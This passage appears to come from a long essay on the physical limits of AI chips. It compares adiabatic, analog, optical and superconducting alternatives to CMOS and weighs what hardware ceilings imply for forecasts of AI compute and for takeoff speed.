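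|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible (adiabatic) logic | Stored energy becomes heat | Recovers most switching energy | Slower and larger circuits |
| Analog computing in memory | Logic is digital and separate from memory | Avoids moving weights | Noise limits precision |
| Optical computing and links | Charge represents data | Sends data far with little extra energy | Components as large as a wavelength |
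| Superconducting logic | Charge represents data | Very low switching energy | Cooling to a few kelvin |

To matter for AI, one of these technologies would have to beat a current GPU on a whole AI task, with cost included. None seems to have done so in results published by early December 2026.

### Charging a circuit slowly

An ordinary CMOS gate loses ½CV² of energy each time it charges its output. Adiabatic logic avoids most of this loss by raising the supply voltage gradually, which keeps the voltage across the transistor small.

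Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, give the standard derivation. A steady current I = CV/T delivers the charge CV in time T. Passing through a resistance R, it produces heat of

E = I²RT ≈ (RC/T) · CV²

The formula holds when T is much longer than RC. After charging, the supply voltage falls just as gradually, and the charge flows back into the supply instead of to ground. Doubling T halves the loss, so in principle the loss can be made arbitrarily small.

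Real circuits also leak, and some of the charge never gets back. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, a paper on software that designs adiabatic circuits, adds a term for each:

E ≈ (RC/T) · CV² + E_fixed + P_leak · T

Suppose a circuit has a capacitance of 1 femtofarad, a resistance of 10 kilohms and a supply of 0.7 volts, and leaks 0.7 nanowatts. Its RC time constant is 10 picoseconds, and charging the capacitor abruptly wastes 245 attojoules (1 aJ is 10⁻¹⁸ joules). If its transistor stops conducting at 0.2 volts, 20 aJ is left stranded on the capacitor.

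| Charging time T | Resistive loss (aJ) | Leakage (aJ) | Fixed loss (aJ) | Total (aJ) | Saving over abrupt charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ns | 49 | 0.07 | 20 | 69 | 3.5-fold |
| 1 ns | 4.9 | 0.7 | 20 | 26 | 10-fold |
| 10 ns | 0.5 | 7 | 20 | 27 | 9-fold |
| 100 ns | 0.05 | 70 | 20 | 90 | 2.7-fold |

The resistive loss falls tenfold with each row, as the simple formula predicts. The total is lowest when charging takes about 2.6 nanoseconds. Charging more slowly than that raises the total because of leakage. The fixed loss matters most near the optimum. Without it, the best saving would be about 66-fold.

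### Why the logic has to be reversible

To recover the charge, a circuit needs a path back to the supply that depends on the data. If a gate has erased the information about which path to open, the charge goes to ground. Thornton points out that this loses the full CV², not just the Landauer limit, which is about a million times smaller. Reversibility is therefore useful long before circuits approach the Landauer limit.

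An AND gate isn't reversible, because three different pairs of inputs give the output 0. A Toffoli gate has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third if both are 1. With 0 as the third input, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs, and applying the gate again restores the 0.

A long calculation made of such gates fills the memory with intermediate results. In 1973, Charles Bennett of IBM found a way to clear them (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The computer runs the calculation forward, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backward to clear everything else. This roughly doubles the number of steps.

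Adiabatic circuits are also larger. Most designs carry each signal on a pair of complementary wires, which about doubles the number of transistors, and they need several power supplies whose voltages rise and fall in sequence. One wire of each pair charges in every cycle, even if the data hasn't changed.

In simulations on TSMC's 16 nm process, the best adiabatic gate that Łukowski and colleagues tested used 5.2 times less energy than its CMOS equivalent at 100 megahertz. The comparison assumes that both gates switch in every cycle. If the CMOS gate switched in fewer than about 19% of cycles, it would use less energy than the adiabatic one. Ho and colleagues take 10% as typical of a whole chip, although busy AI arithmetic circuits probably switch more often.

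### Where the recovered energy goes

The supply has to store the returned charge until the next cycle, usually in an inductor. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a commercially useful system, which DeBenedictis blames on energy loss in the inductor.

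Engineers describe this loss by the quality factor Q. A resonating circuit loses about 2π/Q of its stored energy each cycle, or roughly 30% at a Q of 20. Łukowski and colleagues simulated a supply with inductors of that Q. It used 1.3 milliwatts at 3 gigahertz with nothing attached, and its output distorted noticeably somewhere above 256 gates on each of its four phases, or 1,024 gates in total. Divided among 1,024 gates, this idle power is about 440 aJ per gate per cycle. Their simplest gate used only about 98 aJ at its best combination of speed and energy, so the supply would probably waste more energy than the gates save.

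DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors that store energy in the motion of charges instead of in a magnetic field, so they can be packed closer together. One layer should be enough for a small cryogenic chip that controls quantum bits, but converting an Nvidia B200 would take hundreds of layers. Even DeBenedictis, who supports reversible logic, therefore expects its first uses to be in systems very different from large AI chips.

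### The dispute over reversible computers

Cannell's reasons for expecting reversible computers to stay impractical include their greater size, their lower speed and the loss of automatic error correction. The first two have held up well, but the third is a weaker objection to the circuits that engineers build. Łukowski and colleagues' gates contain a latch that restores each signal, which leaves some energy unrecovered.

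*Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) argues for building adiabatic/reversible circuits. On the industry roadmap it uses, conventional logic becomes only about twice as energy-efficient between 2022 and 2037. The paper's preliminary model gives adiabatic logic an advantage of up to about 400-fold.

That figure applies to chips running at very low power. At standard voltages, the model's best result for 2022 technology is 21 times as many switches per second from the same power, at 0.18 watts per square centimetre. An H100 runs at about 86 watts per square centimetre. Because an adiabatic circuit uses more energy per switch as it speeds up, its advantage is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of power density, and would almost disappear at the H100's level. Stacking 100 layers of logic within the H100's heat budget would give each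 layer 0.86 watts per square centimetre and restore the advantage to about tenfold. Reversible logic therefore makes most sense in tall stacks, which nobody yet knows how to build cheaply.

Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London start-up Vaire Computing, argues that AI suits slow chips because its work can be split among many of them. FirstPrinciples reports Earley's calculation that a chip at half the speed draws a quarter of the power, so two of them do the same work for half the power. At H100 prices, a buyer would spend $30,000 on the second chip to save $1,500 of electricity over five years. The trade makes sense only if chips become much cheaper or a data centre can't get more power.

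Vaire has the most advanced hardware. eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing* says the company aims to build an AI processor approaching 4,000 times the energy efficiency of conventional ones. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that its first test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy in August 2025 than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives a matching figure for an adder at 500 megahertz, which cut energy use by a factor of 1.41 compared with a conventional supply. For a bare array of capacitors, the factor was 1.77.

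TSMC offers a similar 25 to 30% saving with one new full node, without the loss of speed. But Ice River uses an old 22 nm process. Earley also told Clarke in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the team deliberately kept the logic simple because it had concentrated on the power supply. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before. Ice River contains shift registers and adders, so it can't run an AI model.

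### Analog computing inside memory

Analog in-memory chips avoid much of the movement of weights by multiplying where the weights are stored. In a common design, each weight is stored as the conductance G of a memory cell in a grid. The chip applies an input voltage V to each row. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is G × V. The currents in each column add up on their own, so the chip multiplies a whole vector by a matrix in one step.

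An analog circuit's result is a continuous quantity, so noise changes it. If the circuit holds the result as a voltage on a capacitor, thermal noise is about √(kT/C), or 2 millivolts for 1 femtofarad. Dividing 0.7 volts into 16 levels, for 4 bits, leaves 44 millivolts between levels. For 8 bits the gap is under 3 millivolts, and noise would often push the result to the wrong level. Each extra bit halves the gap, so keeping errors equally rare takes four times the capacitance and energy. By comparison, going from 8 to 9 bits makes a digital multiplier only about 1.3 times larger. An analog chip also needs converters to turn its results back into digital numbers, and these can use much of the energy that analog computing saves.

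*An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that combines analog arithmetic with adiabatic charging. The chip used 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than a similar simulated design without energy recovery. It sorted 8-by-8-pixel images of arrows into four directions with over 95% accuracy, compared with 98.65% for the original software. Most wrong neuron outputs occurred when the two voltages being compared were predicted to be within 30 millivolts of each other. The network has only 816 connections and runs at 1 megahertz.

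IBM has tested a much larger system, using a 14 nm chip with 35 million analog memory devices, described in Nature in 2023. The chip performs up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, which is over four times the H100's figure at 8 bits but far below the 95.6 trillion of Dally's digital test chip. Five of the IBM chips stored a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights and came close to the accuracy of the software version, though some of the processing was done off the chips. At the same number of devices per weight, Llama 3 70B would need about 6,000 such chips, while its weights fit in the memory of two H100s.

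Language models also multiply by numbers that change with every token, such as those in the key-value cache. Many analog memories wear out and are slow to rewrite, so a system would still need digital hardware for these multiplications. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* notes that most analog computing companies have failed or switched to digital logic.

### Optical computing and links

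An optical link uses nearly all its energy converting signals between electricity and light at its two ends, while a wire uses energy along every millimetre of its length. At 0.025 picojoules per random bit per millimetre, an on-chip wire would have to be 40 mm long to use as much energy as an optical link that took 1 picojoule per bit. That is longer than the side of any single die, so light is more useful between chips than within them. Companies already use optical links in data centres, and researchers are trying to bring them closer to the processor. *MIT researchers advance toward greater bandwidth, more energy-efficient communications* (Thomson, 2026) describes one such programme, which began in 2022. These links help GPUs exchange data and don't compete with GPUs.

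Computing with light is harder. An optical processor can multiply by controlling how much light passes through a component, and several wavelengths can use the same component at once. But beams of light barely affect each other in ordinary materials, so electronics usually handles memory and any step other than simple multiplication and addition. According to the blog essay, optical components are 10 to 100 times the size of transistors. If that is their length, each takes up 100 to 10,000 times the area. The essay still calls optics the most promising alternative, because sending many signals at once could make up for the size. It also says that optical computing start-ups have recently switched to making links.

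Lightmatter, an American company, has come closest to a fair test against a GPU. In 2025 it reported in Nature that its optical processor had run several complete AI models, including BERT and an image classifier, with accuracy near that of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The processor performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule. The H100 GPU performs 1.4 trillion per joule and is about 15 times as fast.

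### Superconducting logic

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance and switch with Josephson junctions, in which a very thin barrier separates two superconductors. Ordinary superconducting logic represents a bit as a short pulse and uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switch. By the earlier estimate, an H100 uses about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per switch, or 240 times as much.

Cooling cancels this advantage. Even an ideal refrigerator uses about 74 joules to remove 1 joule of heat at 4 kelvin, and real ones use several hundred. If removing each joule took 500 joules, ordinary superconducting logic would need 10⁻¹⁶ joules per switch, twice as much as the H100.

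Adiabatic superconducting logic has a larger energy advantage. In 2020, researchers at Yokohama National University used it to build a small processor that used about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per junction. Including the energy for the same refrigerator raises this to 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, still nearly 70 times less than the H100 uses per switch. But the processor had about 20,000 junctions, compared with 80 billion transistors in an H100, and junctions are much harder to shrink than transistors.

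*Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that switches at −269°C using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy. If that minimum is the Landauer limit at the bit's own temperature, an ideal refrigerator would raise the total to five times the limit at room temperature, so cooling itself saves no energy. That refrigerator would cut the claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips to about 2,000-fold. So far, the result is for a single bit.

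A superconducting AI processor would also need memory to hold its model. If it read Llama 3 70B from ordinary DRAM for one user at a time, even eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would save less than half a per cent of the total energy, because memory uses nearly all of it.

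## What the limits imply for forecasts of AI compute

No alternative to CMOS is ready to run large AI models, so forecasts of AI compute depend on how much CMOS chips can still improve and how many companies can buy and power. Better chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in the compute used to train the largest models. If chips stopped improving tomorrow, AI compute would keep growing for some years because companies would still be buying more of them.

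### Where the growth comes from

The number of operations in a training run is

C = N × P × t × u

Here N is the number of chips, P is each chip's peak number of operations per second, t is the running time in seconds, and u is the utilisation, the share of peak performance the chips achieve in practice. For example, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ 16-bit operations.

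Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown in the largest training runs since 2018. The factors multiply, so each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of all the logarithms.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 38% |
| Running time | 1.53-fold | 31% |
| Performance per chip | 1.41-fold | 25% |
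| Utilisation | 1.1-fold | 7% |

The utilisation figure comes from only 22 models. Leaving it out raises the share of better chips to 27%.

More recent figures lead to a similar result. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that since 2020 training compute has grown 5-fold a year and training cost 3.5-fold a year. Each year, a dollar therefore bought about 1.43 times as much training compute as the year before, which accounts for 22% of the growth in training compute.

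Better chips account for about 44% of the growth in the world's supply of AI compute, or anywhere from a third to a little over half, given the uncertainty in performance per dollar. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, so spending must have grown about 1.7-fold a year. This agrees with the 70% annual growth in capital spending at the largest cloud companies, reported in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Better chips account for a smaller share of the growth in training runs because a developer can also increase a run's compute by training for longer or using more of the world's existing chips, neither of which adds to the total supply.

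Compute can also be written in terms of electricity:

C = W × t × e

where W is the power of the data centre in watts and e is the number of operations it performs per joule. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. These rates correspond to 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year, so operations per joule rose by about 43% a year and supplied 30% of the growth. That is close to the 40% a year that individual chips have achieved.

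Efficiency contributed less to the growth in compute at OpenAI's data centres. Their power capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that their compute grew over the same period from about 100,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit performance of one H100). The 17-fold gain in compute came from 9.5 times as much power and 1.8 times the efficiency. Efficiency improved by 34% a year and supplied about a fifth of the growth.

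Satellite data support the claim that power is growing fast. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of data centres built specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months, which is growth of at least about 2.1-fold a year.

A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the AI chips inside it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Eliminating all the power used outside the chips would therefore roughly double the computation per watt, on top of any further gains in the efficiency of the chips themselves.

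Both formulas count peak operations, which understates recent progress in running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure also reflects memory and the communication between chips, which often limit how fast a model can run.

### When each ceiling would take effect

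Nvidia's Rubin, from 2026, performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, from 2022. The next table shows when efficiency would reach four possible ceilings if it kept improving steadily from Rubin's level. The ceilings are the pessimistic end of Ho and colleagues' ranges for wires (3.5-fold), the estimate for CMOS circuits that resist thermal noise (75-fold), and the middle and top of Ho and colleagues' overall range (200-fold and 1,000-fold). The table uses three rates of improvement. The first two span the recent trend for AI chips, and the third is the slower pace from the H100 to Rubin at 16 bits.

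| Ceiling, relative to the H100 | Improvement left after Rubin | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 2.5 years | Doubling every 3.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 75-fold | 33-fold | 2036 | 2039 | 2043 |
| 200-fold | 87-fold | 2039 | 2042 | 2047 |
| 1,000-fold | 430-fold | 2044 | 2048 | 2055 |

The later dates in forecasts of AI compute are probably too early. On imec's roadmap, the energy that wires use per switch falls only about 2.5-fold by 2038, so the rest of the gain would have to come from design. Chip improvement would more likely slow gradually than continue at a constant rate until it hits a limit.

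Once chips reach a ceiling, further growth in compute depends on spending. The next table gives the annual growth in the amount of compute sold, assuming that performance per dollar stops improving at the same time as performance per joule. In practice, prices could keep falling for longer.

| | Spending grows 70% a year | Spending grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar grows 49% a year | 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
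| Performance per dollar stops growing | 1.7-fold | 1.03-fold |

If chips stopped improving while spending kept growing 70% a year, the amount of compute sold would double every 16 months instead of every nine. But spending can't grow that fast for long. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. At its current growth rate, it would pass 10% of today's world product around 2031 and 100% around 2035. Under every ceiling except the lowest, spending growth would therefore have to slow before chips reached their limit. Once spending grew only as fast as the economy, better chips would supply more than 90% of the remaining growth in compute.

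Manufacturing and electricity lead to a similar result. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that AI data centre capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 gigawatts by 2031, with annual growth slowing from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because chipmakers won't have enough EUV machines. If efficiency also improves by 40% a year, compute would grow about 66-fold over the five years, compared with 12-fold if efficiency doesn't improve. By the end of the period, when power is growing only 1.25-fold a year, efficiency would account for 60% of the growth in compute.

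About 700 EUV machines should exist by 2031, and in theory they could make enough chips to use 780 to 870 gigawatts. Half of that capacity would be enough for the projected 370 gigawatts, though memory and packaging may also be in short supply.

### A year of the world's energy

Ho and colleagues used their efficiency estimate to ask how large a training run could become if energy were the only limit. The world used about 5 × 10²⁰ joules of primary energy in 2021. At their central estimate of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, a year of that energy allows

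5 × 10²⁰ × 2.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.5 × 10³⁵ operations

They round this to 10³⁵ operations, roughly 10 billion times the compute that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The same energy would allow 7 × 10³² operations on H100s.

If training compute grows 5-fold a year, training runs would go from the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, to 10³⁵ operations in about 14 years, or around 2036. The exact ceiling makes little difference to that date because growth is so fast. Each factor of ten in efficiency shifts the date by only 1.4 years, so the difference between a 3.5-fold and a 1,000-fold improvement would shift it by only three and a half years.

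Developers will run into other limits well before they use the whole world's energy. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that delays would cap a training run at about 3 × 10³⁰ operations on the hardware of the time. A model has to process its data in a sequence of steps, each of which takes a minimum time, and larger models need more steps. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra data improve the model less. At the current growth rate, training runs would reach this cap around 2030. Faster links between chips could raise the cap, but more efficient arithmetic would not.

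Running time will probably stop growing even sooner. A developer who starts a run later can use better chips and algorithms, so a very long run wastes time on outdated ones. Suppose the run must finish by a fixed date and lasts L years, while chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. What the run achieves is then proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3-fold a year and hardware progress at 1.35-fold. These give g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. If hardware stopped improving, the best length would rise to 10.9 months. The extra 27% of running time would make up for less than one year of lost hardware progress.

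### How earlier forecasts treated the limits

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when AI could transform the economy, partly by comparing the computation needed to train it with the computation brains perform. According to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Cotra argued in the report that the price of compute would level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude from its 2020 level. This estimate allowed for better transistors, more specialised chips and cheaper manufacturing.

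Progress since then is consistent with Cotra's ceiling but is still too small to test it. At 32% to 49% a year, performance per dollar would have grown 5- to 11-fold between 2020 and 2026, or at most about one of the six orders of magnitude allowed by the ceiling. At those rates, it would reach the ceiling in the 2050s or 2060s.

The ceiling of six orders of magnitude in cost reduction looks too high for CMOS, because even free chips would need electricity. An H100's electricity over five years costs about a tenth as much as the chip, so making chips free would cut the total cost of an operation only 11-fold. If energy efficiency also improved 200-fold, the cost would fall 2,200-fold, or a little over three orders of magnitude. With a 1,000-fold improvement, it would fall by about four orders of magnitude. Counting 4-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones adds roughly one more, so reaching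 six would take much cheaper electricity or a technology outside CMOS.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) analyzed 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. It found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all the gains in speed. Its model extended both trends until they reached assumed limits. The limit on transistor size, sampled mostly from between 0.7 and 3 nm, was reached at a median date of 2030. The number of cores grew until each core had about as few transistors as in any past design, at a median date of 2033. The model projected that progress would end between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second.

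The projection has been accurate so far by its own measure. Nvidia rates the H100 at 6.7 × 10¹³ 32-bit operations per second and Rubin at about 1.3 × 10¹⁴, just inside the predicted final range. But the measure excludes tensor cores, the circuits that already did most AI arithmetic when the projection was made. With tensor cores, the H100 could already perform 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second in 2022, and Rubin performs 4 × 10¹⁵.

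The projection's date for the end of shrinking also depends on node names, because the data set takes each transistor's size from the name of its process. IBM's 0.7 nm generation could enter production around 2031, close to the predicted date. But imec expects gates at its own 0.7 nm node to be 42 nm apart and plans several denser nodes after it, so node names could reach 0.7 nm on schedule without density hitting a limit. The projection's estimate of 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar also seems to be mistaken, because that is the total one such processor would perform in three years, before dividing by its price.

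The compute forecast for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027, includes no physical ceiling. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. It expects chips to improve 1.35-fold a year and production to grow 1.65-fold, with packaging and high-bandwidth memory limiting production. Omitting a ceiling has little effect over such a short period, since even the lowest ceiling in the table above wouldn't take effect before 2027.

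The next table compares several of Dean's figures with what happened, using Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's reported spending and Nvidia's specifications.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Outcome or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million sold, of which about 16 million running |
| AI data-centre power, 2025 | 15 gigawatts | about 30 gigawatts |
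| AI data-centre spending, 2026 | $600 billion | approaching $1 trillion |
| Leading company's compute cost, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute cost, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
| Rubin's 16-bit operations per second | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

Dean was close on the amount of compute but underestimated the power it would need by half. Part of the difference comes from overhead, since Dean allowed about 1 kilowatt of data-centre power for each H100, while Epoch AI's rule of twice the rated power gives 1.4 kilowatts. Dean also overestimated Rubin's 16-bit performance by half. The compute total was still about right because companies spent more and used more electricity.

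Supply may be on track to exceed Dean's forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The stock tripled in 2025, so companies bought about 13 million that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the stock will reach about 53 million. Epoch AI notes signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin sales began.

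Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has considered an intelligence explosion in which AI improves chip technology as well as software and chip production. In such a scenario, chips would still face a physical limit, but AI could help them reach it sooner. If AI made chip research ten times as fast, the 87-fold gain left under Ho and colleagues' central estimate could in principle take about a year and a half instead of 13 to 16 years. In practice, manufacturers would also have to build and equip factories for each new process, which takes years.

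So far, there is much more evidence of AI speeding up software work than of AI speeding up progress in chip technology. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. This doesn't measure how much faster they work. Chips' 16-bit operations per joule rose more slowly between the H100 and Rubin than the longer-term trend would predict.

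### Whether the limits make a sudden takeoff less likely

Cannell used the limits of hardware to predict how suddenly AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them, a transition often called takeoff. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the best possible computer, an AI that matched it could still improve by that factor through better hardware, and might do so quickly by speeding up chip research. If the brain is close to the practical limit, engineers will have made most of the possible hardware improvements by the time their machines match it, which leaves less room for a sudden takeoff.

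Cannell himself expects moderate further improvement, with the power needed for a brain-sized AI falling from about a kilowatt to about 10 watts. At the recent pace, chips alone would take 13 to 17 years to improve that much. A takeoff that depended on better chips would therefore be slow unless AI greatly shortened the time needed to develop and build them.

The inference also assumes that energy efficiency is what limits AI. Steven Byrnes, who disputed Cannell's model of wires, argues that it isn't. Even an AI that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would have a small electricity bill. If the brain uses 10 watts, the AI would use 10 kilowatts, which costs $1 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $2 with the data centre's overhead. The roughly 14 H100s that would draw this much power cost about $430,000, or $10 an hour over a five-year life. The total is still well below the hourly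 pay of most skilled workers in rich countries.

Cannell correctly replies that electricity would limit how many such AIs could run. At 20 kilowatts each, including overhead, the 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2025 could run 1.5 million. The 370 gigawatts projected in Europe 2031 could run about 18 million, and the world's entire energy use could run about 800 million. Efficiency would therefore matter a great deal to a society that wanted billions of human-level AIs, but it matters much less to whether a million AI researchers could transform science.

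AI 2027 illustrates how little chips might have to improve for a takeoff to happen. Dean forecasts that in the last quarter of 2027 the leading company will run 600,000 copies of its models on hardware equivalent to a million H100s. At Dean's figure of 550 watts per H100-equivalent, each copy would use about 0.9 kilowatts, almost the same as Cannell's estimate for a brain-sized AI on existing processors. The number of copies depends on the scenario's assumption of very rapid progress in software, but the chips are only slightly better than the ones companies were already buying in 2026.

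Software can also improve while the hardware stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, with a plausible range from a half to a sixth. Training compute also grows 5-fold a year, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Better chips contribute only about an eighth of that growth.

Prices also show the effect of software. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Over the same period, performance per dollar for newly sold chips less than doubled, judging by the growth rates Epoch AI reports. Most of the price drop must have come from smaller and better models, more efficient ways of running them, and competition.

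AI capabilities have also improved faster without a comparable jump in chip technology. Companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. The change came from a new way of training and using models, but reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, so the gain still depended partly on hardware.

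Software research also needs hardware, because many ideas can be validated only in large experiments. Dean expected a leading company to use 35% of its compute for research experiments by the end of 2027, up from 4% in 2024, as automated researchers produced more ideas than it could test. Slower growth in compute could therefore slow software progress after a delay. This partly restores Cannell's argument, although the constraint would be the total amount of compute, not the efficiency of each chip.

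Companies can increase that total by buying more chips, and recent experience strongly supports this. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a review of an earlier chip-scaling forecast, argues that companies have the money and the motive to scale up AI even if transistors stop shrinking. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Capital spending by five technology companies exceeds worldwide investment in oil and natural gas production, according to the IEA.

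The leading developers can also grow by using a larger share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, quadrupling each year would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

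Larger data centres also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a cluster and using it. If current trends continued, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the paper calculates that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. Using more chips can therefore substitute for using better ones for several years, but not indefinitely.

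Hardware limits did not hold back AI's progress during 2026. In August, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by late July, so the AI behind this work ran mainly on older chips. At 16 bits, the H100 and B200 are about 50 to 200 times less efficient than the middle estimates of the CMOS limit. At the 2025 growth rate, the world's stock of AI compute would have grown by only about 45% in those four months, so most of the increase in AI use must have come from better models and more mathematicians choosing to use them.
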